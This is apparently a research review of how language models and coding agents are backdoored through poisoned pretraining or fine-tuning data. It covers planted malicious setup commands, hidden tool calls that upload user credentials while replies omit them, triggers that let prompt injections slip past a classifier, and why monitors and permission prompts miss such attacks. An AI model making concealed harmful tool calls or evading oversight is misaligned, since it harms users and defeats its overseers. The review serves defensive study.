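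Testing a model before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can badly underestimate the backdoor. Straight after pretraining, the attack's success rate ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three largest models with the file-path trigger. After SFT, it was above 83% for all three.

The later training stages did little to remove the backdoor. DPO had almost no effect with either trigger. RL reduced the rare string's success by about a quarter in the largest model and by more than 40% in the other two, but the file-path trigger's success fell only slightly in the two smaller models and not at all in the largest. None of the clean data was designed to counter the behaviour, and the models almost never produced the command without the trigger, so RL had few chances to penalise it.

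### Why did prose work better than demonstrations?

Demonstrations barely worked. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, they succeeded on 3.2% of prompts after all training, compared with 92.7% for prose. On a single attempt, the figures were 0.1% and 50.9%. With the rare string, demonstrations never exceeded 1% at any model size or training stage.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite, while prose teaches something more like a belief. Clean post-training changes how the model answers but not what it has learned about the path, which it still uses when it chooses a command.

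The paper's figures don't show any overwriting, though. Demonstrations had almost no measurable effect straight after pretraining, and in the largest model SFT increased the file-path success rate from 0.0% to 3.3%. The models may have learned the pattern in a form the test couldn't detect, and SFT may then have erased most of it. But the results fit equally well with the demonstrations never having taught the behaviour properly. The two designs may also differ in variety, since prose can mention the trigger and the command in many settings, while transcripts follow one basic form. The paper suggests that the diversity of the surrounding text may affect this kind of learning.

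Other research supports the idea that models act on claims they learn from documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that presented false claims as true, such as a wrong temperature for baking cakes. The models then used the claims in loosely related estimates, such as the maintenance budget for a bakery's ovens, and often kept asserting them when another model argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were much more brittle. A rule about which command goes with which file path contradicts nothing the model already knows, so it should be one of the easier things to plant. However, Slocum and colleagues challenged the claims with arguments and longer reasoning, which doesn't show that the claims would survive further training.

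Evidence on whether further training removes the effects of poisoning is mixed. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* trained models on documents which claimed that Anthropic's Claude tends to cheat to earn reward, but which contained no examples of cheating. In the largest model of the series, cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses. Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects, including attempts to tamper with the tests that graded the model's code.

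Tice and colleagues added documents about misbehaving AI systems to pretraining, at about 1% of the data, and the base model chose the misaligned option in 51% of test scenarios, up from 45%. After SFT and DPO, however, it chose that option less often than a model trained without the extra documents. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

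So behaviour planted through prose doesn't always survive post-training. In both of these studies the documents described a broad tendency, and post-training contains many examples relevant to how an assistant should behave, but probably none about the attacker's file path. Hu and colleagues' belief explanation is more convincing for a narrow, arbitrary fact like that path than for a change in the model's character.

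The difference between the designs suggests another reason why Zhang and colleagues' safety bypass failed. Their poison took the form of chat transcripts, which may have been a poor way to teach the behaviour. But gibberish and prompt leakage persisted when taught through transcripts, so the format can't be a general obstacle.

Plainer text doesn't always work better either. When Graf and colleagues removed the chat labels from their brand-preference poison, it worked slightly better after SFT in their smallest model (a shift of 9.0 points instead of 7.4) but had almost no effect in the two largest. The unlabelled documents were still questions followed by answers, so this doesn't directly test prose, but it's too early to assume that prose beats transcripts for every behaviour.

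### Is an ordinary path a better trigger?

The file path worked much better than the rare string as a trigger at every model size. After SFT, the attack succeeded on the largest model 92.0% of the time with 982 paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents, and 92.2% of the time with paths from the poison, so the model had learned the general pattern rather than memorised individual paths.

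But the comparison changes the type of task as well as the trigger. The file-path prompts ask for help setting something up, and in the example that Hu and colleagues print, the user wants a remote setup script. Fetching and running a script is a sensible response to such a request, so the backdoor only has to supply the attacker's address. The rare-string prompts are unrelated tasks, and the researchers excluded any that involved downloading or installing software, so the backdoor has to make the agent abandon what the user asked for.

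Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% could therefore come from how well the command fits the request. Putting the rare string into the setup requests would separate the two effects. The position of the string made little difference. When the researchers inserted it at a random point in the task, the attack succeeded on 12.5% of prompts with the largest model, close to the 10.5% when the string was in a separate block of context.

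The published evaluation protocol pairs each rare-string task with a version that lacks the string. It does not describe a similar pairing for the setup requests, where the second version would use a similar path without the attacker's chosen name. A user whose path only resembles the trigger might also receive the malicious command, which would make the backdoor more harmful and easier to discover.

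The good fit between the request and the command helps the attacker in practice, whatever its effect on the statistics. A programmer who asks for a setup script and gets one has little reason to check closely where it comes from, but one who asks for a list of recently changed files may well notice the agent trying to download something.

### Fewer documents and larger models

Hu and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate for the rare-string trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model. At 0.01%, or 50,000 documents, the trigger worked on 0.8% of prompts after all training. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it worked on 1.4%.

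Of 1,000 test prompts, each tried 32 times, 14 (1.4%) produced the command at least once. The command appeared in about 22 of the 32,000 outputs, a single-attempt rate of 0.07%. The same tasks without the trigger never produced it, so the effect in that model seems real, but it's very small.

Each of these figures comes from one training run, and the lower dose did better than one 20 times larger. Hu and colleagues attribute this to random variation between runs, which is plausible given how widely their main results vary. That variation also means the figures can't establish how success depends on dose. The run they used to represent the full 0.1% dose was the best of the three, at 20.0% against an average of 10.5%, so the fall from there looks steeper than it might have with another seed.

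The 92% success rate is for the file-path backdoor, while the backdoor that survived at 0.0005% used the rare string. The abstract reports both in one sentence, so they are easy to mistake for results of the same attack. Nobody has shown that the file-path backdoor works with 2,500 documents, and it failed with that number in the two smaller models.

The planted text in the low-dose run came to about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 gibberish documents were longer and came to about 420,000. With nearly the same amount of text, models of up to 13 billion parameters learned to produce obvious gibberish, while a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command about once in 1,400 attempts. The comparison is imprecise because the studies differ in many ways, including that only the agent had been through post-training. Still, it's some of the best available evidence that harmful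 actions aren't as easy to plant as gibberish.

The main experiments can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough as the training data grows. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents changed. With both held constant, larger models learned the backdoor better. When Anthropic announced the 250-document result in 2025, it criticised experiments of this kind as unrealistic, because a fixed percentage of a very large corpus would be more poison than anyone is likely to plant.

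Some runs in the appendix come closer to the question. In these runs, each training corpus was proportional to the model's size and contained a fixed number of planted documents. The table includes both these and the low-dose runs above. Each success rate is based on 32 attempts after all training and, again, on a single training run.

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15 billion tokens | 1.7B model, 40 billion tokens | 4B model, 100 billion tokens |
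|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not reported |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% | Not reported | 1.4% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| File path | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| File path | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not reported |

Poisoning with 250 documents, the number made famous by the gibberish attack, had no effect in any of the five runs that tried it. These documents were only about an eighth as long as the gibberish ones, so an attacker might do better with longer text.

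The results with 50,000 documents look nothing like a constant-count pattern, but they aren't evidence for a constant share either. The middle model reached 20.8%, far above both the smaller and the larger one. That is also higher than the same size of model reached in the main experiment, where it averaged 4.0% and never exceeded 9.4% despite ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poisoning rate. Either chance strongly affects whether this backdoor works, or the longer clean training in the main experiment weakened it. Only repeated runs could show which. Testing the file-path trigger with 50,000 documents would be especially valuable, since it is the one that had a strong effect at the full dose.

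Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in the largest commercial models, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. That's a reasonable extrapolation if the attacker can maintain the same poisoning rate. In a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, like the one behind K2-Horizon, 0.1% would be about 110 million documents of this length. If the attacker can't plant more than a few thousand, we can infer little about the risk from the trend at 0.1%.

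The three-run averages also make the trend look smoother than it is. With the file path, the effect of size is fairly clear, since even the largest model's lowest run was above the middle model's highest. With the rare string, the middle model's range overlaps with both of the others, and the largest model's lowest run (3.8%) was barely above the smallest model's highest (3.6%). The trend is also the opposite of Graf and colleagues' result for brand preferences, where larger models kept less of the poison's effect after SFT.

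Commercial developers now often add a stage called midtraining, in which they train a model on a smaller amount of higher-quality data after most of its pretraining. Hu and colleagues left this stage out and say it's unknown how it would affect a backdoor. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that it could matter a lot. When they added documents about well-behaved AI systems only in midtraining, the last 10% of base training, they got most of the benefit of including them throughout. Clean data at that point might greatly weaken earlier poison, but poison in the midtraining data might be unusually effective.

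### Filter the data or check the command?

Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can keep this kind of poison out. They recommend using trusted sources, giving less weight to anonymous web text and screening for poison, but they expect the screening to miss some. The prose design contains no agent transcripts for a filter to detect, and when the trigger is a file path, it contains no odd string of characters either. In their experiments, the poison that was harder to spot was also more effective.

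The number of documents required makes the attack harder to carry out than this suggests. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would need roughly 385 million attempts to place 500,000 poisoned documents through web comments. Even 2,500 documents would take nearly two million attempts, for a backdoor that hardly ever fired. An attacker with a better route, such as control of domains that a dataset already includes, would need fewer attempts, but the attack that worked 92.7% of the time is far beyond what one person could do by posting comments.

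Rewriting web text with a language model might also help, since it tends to remove triggers, though it keeps planted claims. The agent attack depends on both a claim and exact strings, including the attacker's address. A rewriting model might copy the address exactly or omit it as irrelevant. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Since clean data can't be guaranteed, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, the attack succeeds only if the agent runs a particular command, so the user's software can intervene just before that. They list several ways to do it:

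- run the agent in an isolated environment, with access only to what the task requires
- allow only approved operations, or ask a person to confirm risky ones
- have a classifier examine each command before it runs

They think such checks are especially suitable for file-path triggers. A defender could delete a suspicious string from the agent's input, but deleting every ordinary path would make the agent useless.

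Asking a person to confirm is probably the weakest of these defenses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the company's agent, and Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests.

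These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and they come from models with no known backdoor. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, who co-wrote the study of poisoned agents, contributed to the article. In a separate test with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier still missed 7% of deliberately designed attacks after improvements, and Anthropic says the classifier doesn't eliminate risk.

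A poisoned agent's command might be harder for the classifier to catch than the clearly dangerous commands in that study. Much legitimate software is installed by fetching a script and running it, and the classifier partly judges whether an action matches what the user wanted. When the user has just asked for a setup script, the command appears to match, and only the address is wrong. If the developer built the classifier from a model trained on the same poisoned pages, it could also have learned the same false fact about the path and fail to flag the command.

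A list of approved addresses avoids both problems, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. The fixed command also helps defenders, because once somebody discovers the attacker's address, security software everywhere can block it, and the backdoor becomes useless even in models that still have it.

That advantage would disappear if an agent composed a different harmful command for each machine it ran on. Hu and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether pretraining poison can plant this behaviour, because every success in the study reproduces one memorised string. They also leave open whether a poisoned coding agent could learn to write weaknesses suited to each codebase it edits, which they consider particularly worrying. Checking commands would do little to prevent this, since an agent can save a flawed function to a file without running anything dangerous, and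 the harm comes later, when other people use the program.

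## Hidden tool calls in fine-tuned agents

An agent acts on other software through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool, such as a command line or an email program, and give the details the tool needs, such as the command to run. The model only writes the request. The program around it, often called a harness, carries out the request and returns the result. The model then makes another call or replies to the user.

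A model can make several tool calls at once, and many users read only the reply. Suppose a user asks an agent which files changed this week. A normal agent makes one call to list the files and reports the answer. A backdoored agent could also make a second call that sends the user's passwords to a stranger, then report only the list.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) planted a hidden tool call through fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues planted a malicious command through pretraining. It also varied the amount of poison much more systematically.

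### How the call stays hidden

The researchers generated about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant does software work from a command line, and turned each into two examples. In the benign example, the system message (background text that the model receives before the user's request) gives a date before a chosen year. In the poisoned example, the date falls in that year, and the assistant makes one extra tool call, which uploads the user's credentials to the attacker's storage. The rest of the conversation, including the assistant's final reply, is identical.

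They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 3,181 examples of each kind. On new requests with the trigger, both models made the malicious call more than 99% of the time, and none of their replies mentioned it. Without the trigger, they made it at most 0.6% of the time. When the researchers put the same upload into the original models' conversations, those models mentioned it in over 90% of their replies. The poisoned models had learned to leave it out because the replies in their training data left it out.

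A further round of RL rewarded the malicious call when the trigger was present, but it didn't make the attack more reliable. Because that round was also poisoned, it doesn't test whether the backdoor would persist through clean training.

These success rates count the calls that a model writes, whether or not they would work. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tests a similar backdoor inside real coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It scores whether the model writes the call separately from whether the call works, because a model can respond to the trigger with a malformed call that fails.

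### Nothing worked below 750 poisoned examples

To find how many poisoned examples the backdoor needs, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4B model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%, which happened in 63 runs. It never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000.

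The researchers conclude that what matters is the number of poisoned examples, not their share. Their claim that grouping the runs by share shows no steady trend is overstated. The backdoor appeared in none of the 18 runs with less than 15% poison and in 21 of the 24 with more than 55%. The rate dipped in between, from 22 of 48 runs to 6 of 17, but the dip is small enough to be chance.

The number of poisoned examples can explain this trend, though. Every run had between 795 and 3,181 benign examples, so runs with a poisoned share below 15% had fewer than 600 poisoned examples, under the threshold of 750. Runs with a share above 55% had more than 970, well over the threshold.

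The result agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding for gibberish and extends it to an agent's actions. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments on safety bypass, and the largest training set had fewer than 6,400 examples. I would be cautious about assuming that 1,000 poisoned examples would work among a million clean ones.

Using 1,000 poisoned examples does not reliably install the backdoor either. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, differing only in their random seed, ended with ASRs of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses, which measure how well a model fits its training data, were almost the same. A developer who unknowingly trained on this data could not tell from the loss whether the backdoor had been installed.

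The threshold of 750 is also specific to this experiment. An earlier attack on agents, BadAgent, used no more than 500 malicious examples, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. It succeeded more than 85% of the time in models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and its success rate generally stayed above 90% after further fine-tuning on clean data. A few hundred malicious examples can therefore be enough, but they made up half of the training data in BadAgent's main experiments and might not work in a much larger dataset.

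### Benign examples tie the call to its trigger

An attacker also needs the backdoor to stay quiet when the trigger is absent. Pallakonda and colleagues found that whether it does depends on the benign data. The table covers the 63 runs in which the backdoor was installed. A backdoor counts as quiet if the model made the malicious call on at most 2% of requests without the trigger.

| Benign examples | Backdoors installed | Quiet without the trigger | Median rate of malicious calls without the trigger |
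|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With few benign examples in its training data, the model learned to upload credentials almost every time it used a tool. This fits Clarke and colleagues' explanation of how clean data ties a behaviour to its trigger, especially since the benign examples here were nearly identical to the poisoned ones.

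Adding poison makes a backdoor more likely to install, but without enough benign data the agent will misbehave for everyone, including testers. Pallakonda and colleagues put the limit at the point where poisoned examples outnumber benign ones. Below that limit, 31 of 36 installed backdoors stayed hidden, compared with 7 of 27 above it. They describe the range of poison that installs a backdoor and keeps it hidden as narrow.

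A minimum number of benign examples would fit the same data even better. With at least 1,988 benign examples, 34 of 35 backdoors stayed quiet, whatever the amount of poison, compared with 4 of 28 with 1,591 or fewer. I picked that cutoff after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, an attacker with about 2,000 benign examples could add more poison without giving the backdoor away.

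Other work suggests that neither rule is general. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attempt to reproduce BadAgent in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With half the data poisoned, the attack succeeded every time, but larger models tended to take the malicious action even without the trigger. That never happened in the original BadAgent experiments, which also poisoned half the data. With 16.6% poisoned, the attack barely worked in one version of the model and failed in another.

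The limit is easy to respect for an attacker who trains a model and publishes it for others to download, which is the kind Pallakonda and colleagues consider. Their method produces a benign example from every conversation it poisons. An outsider who slips examples into a company's dataset has less control. The company will probably supply plenty of clean data, but that data may not resemble the poison closely enough to teach the model when not to make the hidden call.

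### Four ways to look for the hidden call

Pallakonda and colleagues then tried to catch their own agents.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The calls and the conversation | Caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample at high temperature without the trigger | The model's weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | At the highest setting, poisoned models made the call on 2–4% of requests; clean ones never did |
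| Measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights | The original model and a clean model trained in the same way | The largest shift was 2.2 times the clean model's at 4B and 1.5 times at 8B |
| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a similar clean model | No reliable difference |

The first method works in two steps. A small classifier rates every call as safe, a warning or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. A language model then reads the conversation behind each critical call and decides whether the user's request justifies it. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16% of legitimate ones, so the method is usable only with the second step. The second step lowers that rate to 1.73%, at which an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would still have three or four blocked.

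The perfect detection rate applies to only one command, which all 3,181 malicious calls contained. It is encouraging that the classifier had not trained on that command, but the test doesn't show how many other attacks it would recognise. A smaller language model used for the second step missed two malicious calls. In both cases the user had been asking about credentials for the same storage service, so the upload looked relevant. Hu and colleagues' fake setup scripts would exploit the same weakness.

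Sampling at high temperature makes a model choose improbable words more often, which sometimes brings out the malicious call even without the trigger. This method suits someone who has downloaded a model and wants to test it before use. However, the researchers searched for a command they already knew. A defender who doesn't know the command would need something like the classifier to recognise the call, and the researchers did not test sampling and the classifier together.

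The benchmarks failed to reveal the backdoor because, as Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. On one test of truthfulness, the poisoned 8B model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one.

### The adapter study planted a one-word answer

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* planted a backdoor with a few dozen examples, far fewer than 750. It studied adapters, small files of extra weights that people download and add to an existing model. Its models read a prompt and label it with one word as either harmless or a prompt injection, meaning text that tries to hijack an AI system with its own instructions. The backdoor makes the model label an injection as harmless when the trigger comes before it, rather than making the model call a tool.

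The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor. Its average attack success rate was 73% with 20 examples and 31% with 15. The 7-billion-parameter model needed no more than 15 and reached 58% with 5. Because the clean data stayed fixed at 546 examples, the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data rose together, so this study can't show which one matters.

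Even for this simple behaviour, the number of poisoned examples needed depended on the setup. With 25 poisoned examples, the smaller model's attack success rate was 100% with the standard adapter but only 53% with an adapter of half the capacity. Changing the trigger phrase lowered the rate from 100% to 79%.

Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 30 times as many examples as this, but the behaviour is only one reason for the difference. The adapter only has to change one word in a task with two possible answers, while the agent has to write a long command exactly and still do the user's work. The agent's trigger is also subtler, a year within a date instead of a phrase at the start of the prompt. The adapter also trained on its data five or six times, and the agent only twice. Comparing the two thresholds therefore doesn't show how much harder it is to plant a tool call than a label.

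The adapter backdoor could still lead to a malicious tool call, because developers use such classifiers to protect agents. An attacker who knew the trigger could put it in front of a prompt injection to get past the classifier. The agent might then follow the attacker's instructions, even though nobody had poisoned it.

The study also gives a reason to doubt the weight comparison in the *SilentCall* tests. A similar check separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly in the 1.5B model, but in the 7B model it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the poison did. Pallakonda and colleagues compared their poisoned models with only one clean model of each size, so they can't rule out the same problem. Testing the adapters' behaviour with a range of possible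 trigger phrases carried over to the larger model much better than comparing weights did.

### Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints

In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) also discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine.

The number of poisoned examples matters much more when an attacker poisons a dataset than when they publish a poisoned checkpoint. Someone who publishes a checkpoint does the training and can use as many examples as the backdoor needs. Poisoning a dataset means getting the examples past its owner and hoping that training installs the backdoor. Anyone who searched the data for repeated commands would easily find a thousand conversations with the same upload address. An attacker could vary the address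 to avoid this, but the model might then need more examples.

An attacker who controls the checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, and reports that frontier agents can detect the edits. A Korean news report, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026), adds that Claude Code found most of the edits and that nobody had observed the technique in real attacks. That observation applies only to neuron editing and doesn't rule out real attacks through poisoned datasets. The *SilentCall* attack was purely experimental. Its upload address leads to storage that doesn't exist, and the researchers ran nothing against a real system.

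## Why some behaviours need more poison than others

Researchers have planted some backdoors with a few dozen examples and failed to plant others with a hundred million tokens. The table lists the main cases. Most of the amounts are doses that worked, not minimums, because researchers rarely looked for the smallest effective dose.

| Study and behaviour | Poisoned stage | Largest model | Poison | Survived later training? | Left unmeasured |
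|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish | Pretraining | 13B | 250 documents; 100 failed | Not tested | Share of triggered replies affected |
| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish | Pretraining | 7B | About 1 million tokens | Yes, SFT and DPO | Whether count or share matters |
| Zhang and colleagues: safety bypass | Pretraining | 7B | 100 million tokens failed | Never worked reliably | Higher doses, more capable models |
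| Souly and colleagues: safety bypass | SFT | 8B, plus GPT-3.5-turbo | About 100 examples | No, harmless examples nearly removed it | Whether a larger dose would last |
| Rando and Tramèr: safety bypass | Human feedback | 13B | 5%, about 2,100 comparisons | Not tested | Whether count or share matters |
| Guo and colleagues: safety bypass | RL with a checker | 14B | 200 selected items | Mostly, after 100 clean examples | A full later training stage |
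| Aghakhani and colleagues: fixed insecure code | Fine-tuning | 2.7B | 160 files | Not tested | Smallest dose |
| Tran and colleagues: fitted insecure code | Fine-tuning | 70B | About 6,800–16,400 examples | Yes, 8,000 secure scripts | Smallest dose |
| Hubinger and colleagues: vulnerable code | Fine-tuning | A Claude model | Not varied | Often, depending on the model | Smallest dose |
| Hu and colleagues: malicious command after a file path | Pretraining | 4B | About 500,000 documents; 250 failed | Yes, SFT, DPO and RL | Doses in between, at 4B |
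| Pallakonda and colleagues: hidden tool call | SFT | 8B | At least 750 examples, at 4B | Not tested | Datasets above 6,400 examples |

### Half a million poisoned tokens, two results

Two pretraining experiments provide the closest match in dose between different behaviours. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, about 420,000 poisoned tokens reliably made a 13B model produce gibberish. In Hu and colleagues' run with a rare string as the trigger, about 500,000 poisoned tokens made a 4B agent write the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each prompt.

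Some differences between the two runs should have helped the agent attack. It used 2,500 short poisoned documents, while the gibberish attack used 250 long ones, so the trigger appeared at least ten times as often in training. Poison also made up about three times as large a share of the training data. Model size is unlikely to explain the gap, because 2B and 7B models both learned to output gibberish from the same 250 documents.

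Later training is a more plausible cause, since only the agent went through it. But the command appeared on 0.1% of prompts before post-training, 0.6% after SFT, 0.3% after DPO and 1.4% after RL, so there is no sign of a strong backdoor that later faded. One could still have existed, because before post-training the model may have learned the rule without being able to act on it.

Other differences can't be adjusted for. The gibberish documents showed the behaviour, while the agent's poison described it in prose. The gibberish result comes from three runs per model size and the agent result from one, and the two scores measure different things. The comparison is decent evidence that the command was harder to plant, but it doesn't show how many times harder.

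### More complicated triggers need more examples

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, varied the trigger while keeping the behaviour fixed at one hostile phrase. The simplest trigger was a single string. Harder ones required between two and ten strings to appear in the same prompt, and the model had to answer normally if any was missing. Kaneko fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 30 to 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest set that brought the error rate on new prompts down to 5%. Triggers that combined more strings required more examples.

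In another experiment, each prompt was a list of 16 numbers. Under one rule, the trigger was a large number in a secret position. With 100 triggered examples, the models told lists with the trigger from lists without it 53–62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 10,000, their accuracy rose to 86–94%. Under a second rule, the trigger depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and accuracy was only 50–51% even with 10,000 triggered examples. The models still classified 82–87% of the training lists correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

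By comparison, about 100 poisoned examples produced a near-perfect safety bypass in Llama when the trigger was a fixed phrase. The trigger alone might therefore account for a hundredfold difference in the number of poisoned examples needed.

Kaneko's main concern is whether an attacker can plant a trigger rule that no defender could work out. An attacker can't, at least when the defender has the model and enough prompts labelled by whether they set off the backdoor. The attacker trains a model to separate triggers from other prompts. A defender can run the same training on the labelled prompts and get a model that separates them equally well, so the defender needs no more examples than the attacker did. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples.

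In the experiments with combined strings, the defender trained a model to answer yes or no, and needed either the same number of examples as the attacker or roughly three times as many. Getting the labelled prompts is harder, because a developer who has never seen a trigger starts with none. When Kaneko used an automated search to propose likely triggers, the defender needed about three times as many examples again for rules with three to eight strings, and most runs failed at ten. The proof also assumes that the rule reaches the model only through labelled examples, so it doesn't obviously cover poison that states the rule in prose, though a defender who found such a document could read the rule there.

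The hidden tool call may have needed at least 750 examples partly because its trigger, a year inside a date, was complicated. The malicious command is evidence against this explanation, because it worked much better with a family of file paths as the trigger than with one fixed string, which is simpler. Perhaps the paths worked better because the requests that contained them suited the command.

Complicated behaviours may need more poison too, but Kaneko's experiments don't test that. Among the earlier attacks that Souly and colleagues list, only vulnerable code and belief manipulation change the model's output in a targeted way instead of collapsing it. The code studies are consistent with targeted changes needing more poison, since fitted weaknesses used thousands of examples and fixed patterns used 160. The belief study is not, since Graf and colleagues shifted a small model's brand preferences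 by 9.5 points with about 260,000 poisoned tokens, less text than gibberish took. The safety bypass is a bigger problem for this explanation, because it requires a different answer to every request, yet a few dozen fine-tuning examples can plant it.

### When the model already has the ability

That low dose makes sense if the poison only has to teach the model when to do something it can already do. Two other results fit this explanation. The bypass failed for Zhang and colleagues, whose models could not write coherent harmful answers, and Aghakhani and colleagues' attacks were weakest for the insecure pattern that was rarest in ordinary code.

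But models sometimes need many poisoned examples even for behaviours they are already capable of. The Qwen models in the hidden tool-call experiments could already write shell commands but still needed hundreds of poisoned examples. They may have needed some of those to memorise one exact command. Memorisation can't explain Bowen and colleagues' result with four OpenAI models. All four could write web code, but a hundred poisoned examples taught only one of them to insert a flaw when the prompt gave a particular year.

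If prior knowledge lowers the dose, an attacker might plant that knowledge first. The prankster who wants rhymes about Little Ambrick could publish stories in which a fictional assistant, the Bard of Ambrick, answers everything in verse. Later, a few fine-tuning examples might only need to call the model by that name. Neither set of documents would look malicious alone. This hypothesis is untested. A test would compare how many fine-tuning examples the attack needs with and without the earlier stories. Hu and colleagues showed that clean SFT can bring out a rule planted in pretraining, but they didn't poison the SFT data.

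### Narrow training data, broad misconduct

A behaviour probably needs more poison if it has to appear in situations the poison never covered. Kaneko's models failed to generalise on the weighted-sum rule, learning the training lists but nothing that applied to new ones. For the same reason, fitted code weaknesses probably need more examples than a fixed patch.

But models trained on one bad behaviour sometimes pick up others that the attacker never trained. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present also misbehaved on other questions only when it was present. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with risky financial advice. Training on the advice alone made a model misaligned on every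 prompt, but when they added a trigger and general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

Betley's group also taught a model a persona with 90 poisoned examples. When these were mixed with 3,000 harmless examples that the model itself had written, it adopted the persona only when the trigger was present. When trained without the harmless examples, it also adopted the persona when the trigger was absent. The group also described inductive backdoors, in which the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from training data that contains neither, so the number of examples showing the target behaviour would be zero.

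Generalisation may make a model behave badly in many situations, but it gives the attacker little control. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, the trigger produced misaligned answers only about 16% of the time. The backdoor wasn't precise either, since a similar instruction that the model had never seen raised the rate to about 10%, from 5% in the untrained model. Generalisation also won't teach the model an exact string, such as the address of the attacker's server, so behaviours that depend on one still need poison that contains it.

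### Clean data can create a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues use the term "homeopathic learning" for cases in which poisoned data that has little effect alone creates a backdoor once contrasting clean data is added. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user with a particular name asked for a bird and got a bird name that has gone out of use since 1838. When that user then asked general questions, 8.1% of the replies had a 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got bird names still in use raised the figure to 71.9%. A language model judged the replies, and the researchers found it lenient, but the persona stayed rare in replies to users with other names.

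In a small image classifier, clean data helped a poisoned behaviour carry over to new digits. Researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network learned to call those digits 7 when they had the patch, with or without clean data. Without clean data, it did the same for only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which had never appeared in the poison. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%.

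The researchers offer a ridge regression as an explanation. This method predicts an outcome from a few features and penalises large coefficients. Here, one feature is the training task, such as naming birds, and the other is the trigger. The two always occur together in the poison, but the researchers assume that the task is a much larger feature than the trigger, which is only a name. A larger feature needs a smaller coefficient to have the same effect, so the penalty leads the regression to attribute the behaviour mostly to the task. The behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary chat, where the task is absent. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger shifts the attribution to the trigger.

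The share of the planted trait that appears in chat when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that closely matches the poison. The constants a and c represent the penalty. It acts like a extra examples with only the task and c extra examples with only the trigger, none of which show the trait. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500.

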